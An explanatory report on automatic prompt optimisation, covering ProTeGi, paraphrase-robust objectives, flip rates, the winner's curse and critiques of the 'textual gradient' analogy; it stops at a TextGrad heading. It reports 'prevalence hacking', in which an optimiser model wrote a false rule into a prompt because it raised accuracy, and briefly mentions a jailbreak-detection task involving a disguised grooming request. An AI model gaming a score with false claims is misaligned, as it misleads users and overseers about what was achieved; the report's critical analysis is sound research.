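# Automatic prompt optimisation: what ProTeGi and robust prompt search optimise, and what they neglect

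## What a prompt optimiser does, and what robustness means

Automatic prompt optimisation methods use software, rather than a person, to revise the instructions given to a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. These instructions are called the prompt. For example, a prompt might be "Decide whether this comment is hate speech. Answer yes or no." The comment is the input, which follows the prompt and changes from case to case while the prompt stays the same.

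Small differences in a prompt can change a language model's answers. In an example from *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), a programmer adds a grammatical article to the description of one category, and GPT-3.5 classifies the same question differently. People who build on these models have therefore spent a lot of time trying different wordings. A prompt optimiser automates this by proposing new versions of a prompt, scoring them and keeping the best.

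The task model carries out the task, which here is sorting comments. The optimiser model criticises and rewrites the prompt, and one model may fill both roles. Scoring a prompt usually requires labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. If the task model sorts 44 of 50 labelled comments correctly with a given prompt, that prompt's accuracy on those examples is 88%.

### Propose, score, select

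The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompt optimisation as a search. The optimiser edits a seed prompt into a pool of candidates. It then repeatedly evaluates the pool, discards the weaker candidates and makes new ones from the rest.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of this loop. The program runs the current prompt on a set of training examples and collects the ones the task model got wrong. It gives the prompt and those failures to the optimiser model and asks for revised versions. It then scores the revisions on a validation set, a separate group of labelled examples, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats the loop, up to three times. The experimenters used between 100 and 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing among revisions. They kept a further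 group, the test set, out of the search and used it only to measure the winning prompt. A score from the validation set would overstate how well the prompt performs, because the search chose that prompt for doing well on those examples.

Google Cloud sells a prompt optimiser that runs the same loop. Its *Data-driven prompt optimizer* page recommends 50 to 100 sample prompts, though it says that as few as five can work, and the product returns the rewritten instructions with the best evaluation score. Customers can combine several metrics with weights. The standard metrics cover qualities such as fluency, safety and exact match with a reference answer, and none measures what happens when somebody rewords the instructions. Customers can supply a custom metric, but the documented function receives a response and its reference answer, so it has no obvious way to compare answers across wordings.

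### Four things a search can maximise

The quantity by which a search ranks its candidates is its objective. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) state the usual one in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, the paper that introduced ProTeGi, an optimiser that edits a prompt in response to written criticism of its errors. With the notation slightly simplified, the best prompt is

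p* = argmax m(p, D)

where p ranges over all coherent text, D is a set of labelled examples and m is a metric. The formula picks out whichever prompt scores highest on D. No program can try every text, so an optimiser returns an approximation. The metric here will be accuracy. The ProTeGi experiments used F1, a related score that balances false alarms against misses.

Only one wording of each candidate enters that formula. The alternatives also look at paraphrases, rewordings of the instruction that keep its meaning. Write a(p) for the accuracy of a prompt as it stands, and p₁ to pₖ for k paraphrases of it. One option is to maximise the mean:

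M(p) = [a(p) + a(p₁) + … + a(pₖ)] / (k + 1)

Errica and colleagues use an average of this kind for measurement rather than search, reporting F1 across 30 wordings of each task description.

A more cautious search maximises worst-case accuracy, the lowest figure among the wordings tested:

W(p) = min{a(p), a(p₁), …, a(pₖ)}

*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in an optimiser called TARE, which looks for the prompt whose worst paraphrase within a set distance has the smallest loss, a measure of error. In practice, TARE samples a handful of paraphrases and uses the worst of them to approximate the worst of all. Adding paraphrases to the sample can only make the worst result worse or leave it unchanged, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if both come from similar numbers and kinds of paraphrase.

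The remaining option keeps accuracy under the original wording and subtracts a penalty for instability:

J(p) = a(p) − λF(p)

F(p) is the flip rate, roughly the share of answers that change under paraphrase, and λ sets the penalty for those changes. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) optimise an objective of this form in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*. They give accuracy and stability a weight of one half each, which ranks prompts exactly as λ = 1 does. Setting the stability weight to zero gives the accuracy-only search.

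The highest-scoring prompt may not be the most robust to paraphrasing. Suppose prompt A scores 88% and its three paraphrases score 86%, 71% and 64%, while prompt B scores 84% and its paraphrases score 83%, 82% and 81%.

| Objective | Prompt A | Prompt B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as written | 88 | 84 | A |
| Mean over all four wordings | 77.25 | 82.5 | B |
| Worst case | 64 | 81 | B |
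| Accuracy minus flip rate (λ = 1) | 49.7 to 73.7 | 50 to 82 | Not settled |

The last row gives ranges because accuracy figures only put limits on the flip rate. When A's accuracy drops from 88% to 64%, at least 24% of its answers must have changed. Averaging this minimum over A's three paraphrases gives a flip rate of at least 14.3%. For B the minimum is 2%. If both flip rates are at their minimums, B beats A for any λ above about 0.32.

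But B could be much less steady than it looks. The model gets 16 questions in 100 wrong with B's original wording and 17 wrong with its first paraphrase. If those are entirely different questions, 33 answers have changed even though accuracy differs by only one point. Across all three paraphrases, B's flip rate could reach 34%, well above the lowest flip rate possible for A.

### Counting the answers that change

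Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question set correctly under one wording of the prompt, and questions 3 to 10 correctly under a paraphrase. Accuracy is 80% both times, but the answers differ on questions 1, 2, 9 and 10, a flip rate of 40%. The accuracy figure doesn't show that anyone relying on the answer to question 1 would get a wrong one under the paraphrase.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues define the flip rate by first computing, for each input, the share of paraphrases that produce a different answer from the original prompt. The flip rate is the average of those shares over all inputs. They also record whether each input flips under any paraphrase, which is a harsher test. If one paraphrase in ten changes the answer on every input and the other nine never do, the flip rate is 10%, but every input has flipped at least once.

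*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) separates a similar pair of measures for models that judge a robot's progress towards a goal described in words. Its flip rate compares each paraphrase with the original instruction. Its "score crossing rate" counts the robot trajectories that receive a failure-level score under one paraphrase and a success-level score under another. A report that gives only one of these rates should make clear which one.

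A team can count flips on unlabelled inputs, because it doesn't need to know the correct answers. Errica and colleagues define a measure called "sensitivity" that also needs no labels, and no reference wording either. It is the normalised entropy, a measure of spread, of the categories that a model assigns to one input across many rephrasings. Sensitivity is 0 when every rephrasing yields the same category and 1 when the answers divide evenly among all the categories.

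Because a flip rate is computed without labels, it also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of reordered multiple-choice options, points out that an item that keeps one wrong answer never flips. A prompt that made the task model answer "no" to everything would have a flip rate of zero. The fourth objective therefore pairs the penalty with accuracy.

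### Five changes that share a name

Researchers call a prompt robust, or stable, when its performance holds up under some change. They use these terms for at least five different kinds of change, and a prompt can be robust to one but not to another.

The paraphrase objectives address changes in the wording of the instruction, with the inputs and the task model held fixed. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for counting objects. A "helpful counting assistant" becomes a "supportive" one and "count" becomes "tally", while the request to reason step by step and the rule about giving only a final number stay the same. In this report, paraphrase stability means steadiness under this kind of rewording alone.

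The input text can be altered without changing the instruction, for example by adding a typing error to the comment that the model has to classify or surrounding the comment with irrelevant material. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines irrelevant context and finds that overall accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. Those changes are partly systematic. When the researchers randomly split their measurements into two halves and compared the effects on each question, the correlations between the halves ranged from 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b on one benchmark to 0.90 for Mistral-Large-3 on another.

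Under a distribution shift, the inputs come from a different population, though nobody has tampered with any single input. For example, someone might tune a prompt on restaurant reviews and then use it on laptop reviews. Kolbeinsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts tuned on one labelled group often failed on another, unlabelled group. Testing paraphrases on restaurant reviews alone would not reveal such a failure.

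A model may produce different outputs when the same prompt is run again. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. On exact repeats, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the smaller llama3.1-8b in about 9%. Altered inputs raised the figures to 57% and 27%. These figures measure differences in text, so outputs counted as distinct may still contain the same answer.

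Accuracy can also vary between runs. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight tasks at settings meant to be deterministic and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. Accuracy is sometimes more stable. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% on each of three runs of the same task.

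Any measurement of paraphrase stability should include reruns of the original prompt as a control, because some answers would change even without a paraphrase. If a model changes 5% of its answers between two runs of the same prompt, a change of 8% under paraphrase is weak evidence that the wording had much effect.

The fifth change is to the task model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts optimised for one model at solving chess puzzles and tested them on other models. Average accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and did not change in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, so an optimised prompt can also help a model it was not optimised for. But accuracy fell in about a third of pairings, which is reason enough to test a prompt again after switching models.

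### When anyone rewords the prompt

How much A's bad paraphrases should count against it depends on whether anyone will run them, and in some settings people will. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who work on a system that extracts facts from medical records, describe the same model being used with a vendor's default prompt, an institution's own template and the local tweaks of teams "trying to 'make it behave'". A prompt that one team has validated may be reworded before another team uses it.

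*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) classified 1,463 prompt changes from 243 GitHub projects. Rephrasings that kept the meaning made up 17.4%, formatting changes 7.9%, and spelling or grammar corrections 4.9%. Nearly two thirds of the changes added, removed or altered content, and rephrasings often came with an added instruction. A prompt that performs consistently when paraphrased may still do worse after an edit that changes what it asks for.

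Vendors also revise their system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before a user's first message. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) traced 12 dated releases of the system prompt that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet models. Additions and removals together averaged 1,319 words from one release to the next. That figure covers edits of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the change was paraphrase.

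At other times nobody changes the wording. DSPy, a framework for building language-model programs, can save optimised instructions to a file and load them later, as its page *Saving a program and reloading it* explains. If a company reuses the winning prompt verbatim in this way, A's low scores on paraphrases don't matter, and the relevant comparison is A's 88 against B's 84. The saved file does not fix the choice of model, however, so the same instructions can later run on a different one. A high score on paraphrases would not have tested for that change.

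## ProTeGi: rewriting a prompt from criticism of its errors

ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients) improves a prompt by showing a language model some examples that went wrong under it, asking what is wrong with the prompt, and then asking for a version that fixes the fault. Pryzant and colleagues, who developed it at Microsoft, call each written criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that guides the training of neural networks. ProTeGi only has to send text to a model and read the reply, so it works with commercial models whose internals are private.

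### One round of the search

The search starts from a seed prompt, which Pryzant and colleagues had machine-learning engineers write in one quick pass. The seed for detecting hate speech consists of the question "Is the following text hate speech?", an instruction to answer Yes or No, and two worked examples. The examples stay the same throughout the search.

In each round, ProTeGi takes every prompt it currently holds through the first five of these steps, then pools the results for the sixth:

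1. Run the prompt on a random minibatch of 64 labelled examples and collect the task model's errors.
2. Sort the errors into groups of four. Show the optimiser model the prompt and one group of errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. Each reason is a textual gradient.
3. For each reason, show the optimiser model the prompt, the errors and the reason, and ask for an improved prompt.
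4. Ask for two paraphrases of each improved prompt.
5. Keep eight of the new candidates, chosen at random, to limit the cost.
6. Estimate the F1 score of the pooled candidates and keep the best four.

The four surviving prompts form the "beam". A beam search carries several candidates forward instead of only the best one, because a prompt that ranks third now may lead to the best prompt later. ProTeGi runs for six rounds.

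If a prompt gets 16 of the 64 examples wrong, the errors form four groups, which lead to 16 criticisms and 16 edited prompts. Paraphrasing adds another 32 prompts, for a total of 48 new candidates, and ProTeGi keeps eight of these at random. With four prompts on the beam, 32 candidates would reach the final step.

Pryzant and colleagues give one example of an edit for the hate-speech task. The task model had answered Yes to a comment that the human label marked No. The comment was about a man facing at most 27 years in prison in New Zealand, and its writer sarcastically asked whether Muslim lives matter. According to the criticism, the prompt assumed that hate speech is always explicit and direct, while this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The edited prompt asks whether the text targets a group of people because of their religion, gender or other personal characteristics.

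The criticism misdiagnoses the error. A model that recognised only explicit hate speech would miss sarcastic examples, but here the model labelled a sarcastic comment as hate speech when it was not. The edit also does not address sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the optimiser model did not use the gradient properly and instead used its own knowledge to redefine hate speech. The new definition may still work better than the bare question because it is more specific.

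Other edits were worse. In the jailbreak task, the model has to detect attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, and it had missed a request for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The resulting edit changed the task by telling the model to detect messages about child grooming. An edit for the Liar dataset of true and false statements would reverse the labels if the model followed it, which Pryzant and colleagues do not mention. The seed prompt tells the model to answer Yes if a statement is a lie, but the edited prompt tells it to answer Yes if the statement is true. ProTeGi can tolerate bad edits because it scores the candidates before keeping any.

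### Spending a limited number of tests

Testing every candidate on all the labelled examples would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: a gambler with a limited number of coins wants to find the machines that pay best. Here each prompt is a machine, and testing it on a few random examples is a pull of the lever. The default method, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the next prompt to test with this formula:

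next prompt = argmax [ Qₜ(p) + c √(log t / Nₜ(p)) ]

Qₜ(p) is the prompt's estimated score at step t, Nₜ(p) is the number of examples used to test it so far, and c is a constant that Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. A prompt gets the next test either because it has scored well or because it has had few tests. Suppose that at step 20 one prompt has a score of 0.80 from 40 examples and another has 0.74 from 10. The bonuses are about 0.55 and 1.09, which bring the totals to 1.35 and 1.83, so the second prompt is tested next. When the budget runs out, ProTeGi keeps the four prompts with the highest estimated scores, ignoring the bonuses.

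### Paraphrases as extra candidates

ProTeGi paraphrases its edits in every round to explore wordings close to each edit. Its paraphrasing instruction, "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning", comes from APE, an earlier optimiser. Each paraphrase enters the pool as a separate candidate and competes on its own F1 score, so ProTeGi does not select for prompts whose performance stays stable when they are paraphrased.

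Suppose an edit scores 88% and its two paraphrases score 71% and 64%. ProTeGi keeps the edit and drops the paraphrases, without lowering the edit's score to reflect theirs. It also doesn't test whether rewording the final prompt changes its score. The clinical optimiser of Kolbeinsson and colleagues, by contrast, subtracts a penalty when answers change under paraphrase.

ProTeGi would also need a different procedure to collect the necessary scores. In the example with 48 candidates, an edit has only about a 1 in 300 chance of surviving the random cull along with both its paraphrases. The bandit method then tests weak candidates only a few times, which is sensible for finding the best candidate but gives only a rough estimate of how badly the weak ones do.

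Picking the best wording from each family of paraphrases could favour unstable families, because when two families have the same average score, the one with more spread will usually have the higher top score. This statistical argument doesn't establish that ProTeGi's prompts are less stable than others.

The paraphrases would need checking before anyone used them to measure stability, because paraphrasing can change a prompt's meaning. For the hate-speech seed, Pryzant and colleagues print the paraphrase "Is the text that follows offensive?", which comes from a baseline that uses paraphrasing alone. Many offensive comments are not hate speech, so this prompt asks for a different judgement. That is harmless in a search for better candidates, but it would spoil a measurement of how the model responds to different wordings of the same instruction.

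### The 2023 results

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no classification tasks: detecting jailbreak attempts, hate speech (the Ethos dataset), false statements (Liar) and sarcasm in Arabic. For each task they sampled 50 examples for development and 150 for testing, and they averaged the results of three trials. The minibatches of 64 were larger than the development set, so they may have come from other labelled data. All experiments used a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, except for a comparison of base models.

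On average, ProTeGi improved on the seed prompt by 15.3%. It beat Monte Carlo search by 3.9% and a reinforcement-learning baseline by 8.2%. Monte Carlo search paraphrases prompts without looking at their errors, while the reinforcement-learning baseline adds, swaps and deletes phrases. The abstract's figure of "up to 31%" is the largest improvement over a seed prompt. The 3.9% better indicates what the criticism contributed, because the seeds were quick drafts and Monte Carlo search had the same number of new candidates to choose from.

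A separate experiment ran both methods 12 times with a small budget of six test queries per candidate. It produced these accuracies, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets:

| Task | Monte Carlo search | ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 76% (0.9) | 81% (0.6) |
| Liar | 62% (0.7) | 64% (0.5) |
| Ethos | 94% (0.1) | 95% (0.3) |
| Sarcasm | 86% (0.2) | 87% (0.3) |

ProTeGi won each time, but by only one point on two of the tasks. The standard errors describe variation between runs, so if every run used the same 150 test examples, they leave out the variation from sampling those examples.

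How ProTeGi selects prompts also affected its results. With beam search, it reached an F1 of 0.85 on Jailbreak, 0.67 on Liar and 0.88 on Sarcasm. A greedy search that followed one prompt at a time scored 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85, and a single large round of candidates did about as well as the greedy search. With 50 evaluations per candidate, allocating the evaluations by UCB instead of evenly raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.85 on Jailbreak and from 0.61 to 0.66 on Liar. These gains were at least as large as the average gain from using criticism instead of blind paraphrasing.

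Test scores peaked after about three rounds. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search either began to overfit, fitting quirks of the training examples, or got stuck. The simplest faults may also have been fixed by then. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed prompt often helped. On TREC, a question-sorting benchmark, 75 to 100% of the first candidates improved on the seed. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the prompt they would replace. Using stronger optimiser models changed this little.

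### Reporting the best of four

Pryzant and colleagues report test F1 "based on maxpooling over the final beam of candidates". Maxpooling means taking the maximum, so the most natural reading is that they scored all four final prompts on the test set and reported the highest score. The wording doesn't quite rule out that they used development data to pick one of the four and tested only that one, which would avoid the upward bias from choosing a prompt by its test score.

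*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that equally good prompts get slightly different scores on any finite set of examples, so choosing the prompt with the best test score tends to favour one that happened to suit the sample. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If four prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, each one's measured accuracy on 150 examples will have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Hu and Tang give the expected maximum of four independent draws as 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the four would appear about three points better than it is. The prompts on a beam resemble one another and face the same test questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores,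 the inflation falls to about 1.5 points. Averaging over three trials does not remove it, because each trial's maximum is biased upward.

The seed prompt's score has no such inflation, because there is only one seed prompt. The 15.3% gain therefore includes any inflation in ProTeGi's score. The comparison with Monte Carlo search is safer if its score was also a maximum over several prompts, but ProTeGi's score may still be more inflated. Pryzant and colleagues observe that ProTeGi's prompts vary more than the baselines' prompts, and luck raises the maximum more in a more varied group.

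*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the gain from the best prompt in a pool with the gain expected by chance. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the best prompt improved balanced accuracy for the worst-served group by 0.019, less than the 0.027 expected by chance from the best of 36 equally good prompts. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance level. The gain from the best of many prompts can therefore reflect a real improvement, but readers need to know the chance level to judge whether it does.

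### ProTeGi on newer models

Three groups reran ProTeGi in 2026 to compare it with their own methods. They had little incentive to make it perform well, so their results may understate what it can do.

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ProTeGi using GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for GPT-5.4-mini. ProTeGi raised accuracy from 18% to 20% on hard object-counting problems, from 24% to 32% on geometric shapes and from 27.5% to 32.1% on programming problems. The starting prompt already scored 98.0% on grade-school mathematics, and ProTeGi raised this to 98.2%.

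In *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair*, Ren, Liu and Tan (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini a "cheat sheet" of rules for four reasoning tasks and used ProTeGi to improve it. Accuracy on 400 test questions rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, a gain of 2 points with a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to +5.5. The net gain was eight answers because ProTeGi corrected 32 but broke 24 that had been right, so the new prompt would be worse for someone who relied on those 24.

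In *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026), ProTeGi averaged 83.5% on eight classification datasets with test sets fixed in advance, against 84.7% for ERGO, the researchers' own error-driven method. ProTeGi used 11,533 model calls per run, nearly eight times as many as ERGO. The comparison doesn't show how much ProTeGi improved on the seed prompt.

### How far the gradient analogy holds

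In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of a model's parameters would change the loss. Training repeatedly moves the parameters the other way:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the size of the step. In ProTeGi the prompt takes the place of θ, the criticism takes the place of ∇L, and the edit takes the place of the subtraction. There is no α, because the optimiser model decides how much to rewrite. For a real gradient, a small enough step in the right direction is certain to lower the loss on the examples that produced it. No such guarantee applies to an edit.

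In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gradient analogy predicts what prompt optimisers do. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles called Web of Lies, and arithmetic with invented operators. Their optimiser followed the analogy more literally than ProTeGi does. It prompted a model for ways to improve the answers, then for changes to the prompt that would produce such answers, and then for the new prompt. These steps imitate the chain rule of calculus, an idea that TextGrad and similar packages extend to whole pipelines.

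A network trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers, so an optimiser that followed real gradients should produce a worse prompt when given false answers. Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with false ones and found no significant drop in test accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Leaving the answers out did reduce accuracy on Web of Lies, in runs that adopted each new prompt without checking it first. They argue that optimisation mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within the length limit, which an optimiser model can learn to recommend even from false answers.

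Other predictions were little better supported. Asking for a new prompt in a single step, without the chain of criticisms, was significantly worse only on Web of Lies, again in the unchecked runs (p = 0.0037). Over 100 steps on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was no higher after ten passes than after one, whereas a neural network trained that way would normally fit them increasingly closely. The optimiser also failed to learn the answers when the 30 questions were given consistently wrong ones.

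The tests behind these null results could have missed real effects, especially smaller ones. Most of the comparisons without validation used 30 runs per condition, which gave roughly a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. Runs that validated each new prompt before adopting it were expensive, so there were only five per condition, and the chance of detecting a large effect fell to 12%. Melcer and colleagues also describe ProTeGi as a hybrid method and leave hybrids out of their tests. Their optimiser had no beam search, bandit selection or added paraphrases, so the findings concern the criticism step more than the whole algorithm.

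A follow-up experiment helps explain why ProTeGi's selection step mattered so much. On Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues varied the number of new prompts that the optimiser tried at each step before keeping the best. Checking a single new prompt was not significantly better than adopting it unchecked (p = 0.44), but choosing the best of five was (p = 0.0014). In this setting, most of the benefit of checking seems to come from having more chances to find a good prompt, which is closer to guided search than to gradient descent.

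### A false instruction that raised accuracy

A Web of Lies puzzle describes who accuses whom of lying and asks whether each of three characters tells the truth. If the clues don't settle this for a character, the correct answer is "unknown". Such cases are uncommon, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

Melcer and colleagues took one of the best-performing prompts and tested each of its eight sections by removing it and by using it alone. The gain came from the third section, which tells the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because "these puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false, but the instruction raised accuracy by steering the model away from an answer it gave too often. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

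They also traced where the instruction came from. In this version of the experiment, a second language model judged the answers, and the answer key was used only to improve the judge. In one batch, the task model answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The judge gave the answer a score of zero and said that all three told the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The next criticism correctly stated that the task model gave up too easily, but it also stated that the puzzles always have definite answers. The optimiser model wrote this into the prompt, and within two rounds a warning against concluding "unknown" too early had become the stricter version in capitals.

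Optimisers that saw the real answers had to allow for some unknowns. They usually wrote softer and more truthful advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. Claude often followed this advice only partly and still answered "unknown", which lowered accuracy.

ProTeGi includes real labels in its criticisms, which makes this mistake less likely. But it too ranks prompts by score alone, so it will keep a false rule that raises the score. The Web of Lies prompt would do worse on a set of puzzles with more undetermined characters.

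### What written criticism is good for

The analogy can suggest a useful procedure even if it is wrong about the mechanism. An engineer following it looks at errors, describes what they have in common and changes the prompt accordingly, and there is reasonable evidence that this works better than rewording at random. In Melcer and colleagues' own experiments, paraphrasing alone did not significantly improve on the default prompt. Simply asking for a better prompt helped on two of the three datasets, but error-based feedback helped more on arithmetic and, in unchecked runs, on Web of Lies.

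Criticising errors also seems to work better than criticising correct answers. In a hand-picked illustration, Xu and colleagues updated a prompt with 74.1% accuracy once, using a single example. Feedback on a wrong answer raised accuracy to 88.9%, while feedback on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. In fuller runs on three benchmarks, optimising only on correct answers left accuracy within two points of its starting value. The gradient analogy only partly fits these results, because an example with no error should produce no gradient and leave the prompt unchanged.

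Xu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall from 88.9% to 73.2% by the twelfth step when they kept revising a prompt for its hardest cases without checking the easier ones. By then the prompt had grown past 1,000 tokens. This looks like the overfitting that Melcer and colleagues did not find, but the task model was the much older GPT-3.5, and a long, confusing prompt can perform worse on new questions without fitting the old ones any better.

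Models appear to act on the feedback they receive. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), a language model designed molecules from written feedback, and a second model judged whether each design was closer to the real feedback or to a scrambled version. The second model chose the real feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons. However, designing molecules is very different from rewriting prompts, and ProTeGi's hate-speech edit shows that a model can also fail to act on a criticism.

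Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence that criticism can extract specific information from the labels. The TREC benchmark files questions about companies and other organisations under "human beings", which nobody could guess from the category names. From one misclassified question about a Japanese electronics company, ERGO generated a rule covering organisations in general. The rule corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions across the runs.

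Wrong labels would presumably have ruined that rule. The answers in Web of Lies follow from logic rather than a labelling convention, so the prompt mainly needs to keep the model working through the problem. Hate-speech detection is more like TREC, because the labels depend on where annotators chose to draw the line. So the wrong-label result may not carry over to the tasks on which Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi. Running ProTeGi on Ethos with scrambled labels in the criticism step and correct labels for scoring would test this directly.

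A criticism can also leave out important details. *MoMHa* (2026) describes an optimiser for the software around a language model. This software may call the model several times to answer one question. On a synthetic text-classification task, the optimiser reached 41.0% accuracy when given only scores, 34.9% when also given written summaries, and 57.0% when given full records of each run. The likely explanation is that the summaries did not show which call had failed. ProTeGi is less prone to this problem because its editing step receives the misclassified examples along with the criticism.

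## The case for optimising accuracy alone

When a company reuses a saved prompt verbatim, its users need correct answers to new questions, and accuracy on a test set estimates how often they will get them. Testing paraphrases that nobody will run uses model calls that could have gone towards finding a better prompt.

The argument can survive some rewording. Suppose that a share q of requests run under a paraphrase and the rest under the original wording. Expected accuracy is then

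(1 − q) a(p) + q r(p)

where r(p) is the average accuracy of the paraphrases in use. Prompt A from the earlier example scores 88% as written and averages 73.7% over its paraphrases, while prompt B scores 84% and averages 82%. A produces more correct answers as long as q is below about 0.32, so rewordings would have to handle nearly a third of the traffic before B became the better choice.

That calculation uses an average, and an unlucky team could adopt A's 64% paraphrase for everything. The team can avoid this by running any new wording on the labelled examples before adopting it. This takes as much compute as testing one paraphrase during the search, but the team tests only wordings that somebody wants to use. It works only if people run the test. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) cites a study in which developers left 78% of prompt changes undocumented, and people who don't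 record an edit may well not test it either.

Most optimisers optimise accuracy alone. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that recent algorithms "all optimize the same objective", the expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is accuracy on new inputs. TARE and the clinical optimiser of Kolbeinsson and colleagues are exceptions because they score paraphrases, but the claim describes the best-known methods well. Those methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates and which ones they keep.

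### From single words to whole instructions

AutoPrompt (2020) used a model's numerical gradients to choose the words of a prompt, which required access to the model's internals. RLPrompt (2022) chose a few words by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Its prompts worked but were often ungrammatical. GrIPS (2022) started from a human-written instruction and deleted, swapped, paraphrased or added phrases.

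Later methods had language models write whole instructions. APE samples many candidates from a model and keeps those with the best scores. OPRO gives the optimiser model earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder use evolutionary search, in which a model alters or combines prompts and the higher-scoring ones go into the next round.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods with its own optimiser, GRACE, using DeepSeek-V3 as the task model. On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the starting prompt averaged 77.5%. EvoPrompt raised this to 81.2%, OPRO to 85.5%, ProTeGi to 88.1% and GRACE to 94.1%. Shi and colleagues attribute EvoPrompt's small gain to a lack of direction, because its variants stay close in meaning to the original prompt.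 These variants, like ProTeGi's paraphrases, serve only as extra candidates.

### MIPROv2: choosing instructions and examples together

Many applications call a language model several times for each request. One call might write a search query and another might answer the question from the search results. Developers often have labels only for the final answer, so they can't tell directly which prompt caused an error. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, developed MIPRO for this situation. MIPROv2 is a later version. The method chooses both the instructions and the demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt:

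1. Run the program on training inputs and keep the records of runs whose final answers score well. The input and output of each call in those runs become possible demonstrations.
2. Give the optimiser model a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some demonstrations, and ask for several possible instructions for each call.
3. Test combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small random batches. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict which combinations will do well, and this guides the choice of the next one to test.
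4. At intervals, test the combination with the highest average on the whole training set. At the end, return the best of those that received this full test.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B as the task model, and it beat the other optimisers on five. On HotPotQA, where each question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 46.4%. Most of the gain came from demonstrations. Optimising them alone reached 46.2%, while optimising instructions alone reached at most 39.3%. Instructions mattered more on a version of HotPotQA with added rules about the answer's format, where optimising instructions alone scored 14.6%, demonstrations alone 10.4% and both together 23.3%.

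A spelling mistake in these experiments shows how much the wording of a seed prompt can matter. The prompt for classifying iris flowers spelled the species "versicolor" as "versicolour". Before optimisation, accuracy was 32.0% with the misspelling and 40.9% without it. After MIPRO optimised each version, accuracy was 68.7% and 88.6%. Optimisation added more accuracy than the misspelling had removed, but starting from the correct spelling still gave a much better result. Part of the gap may come from answers that copied the misspelling and so failed to match the label.

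### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

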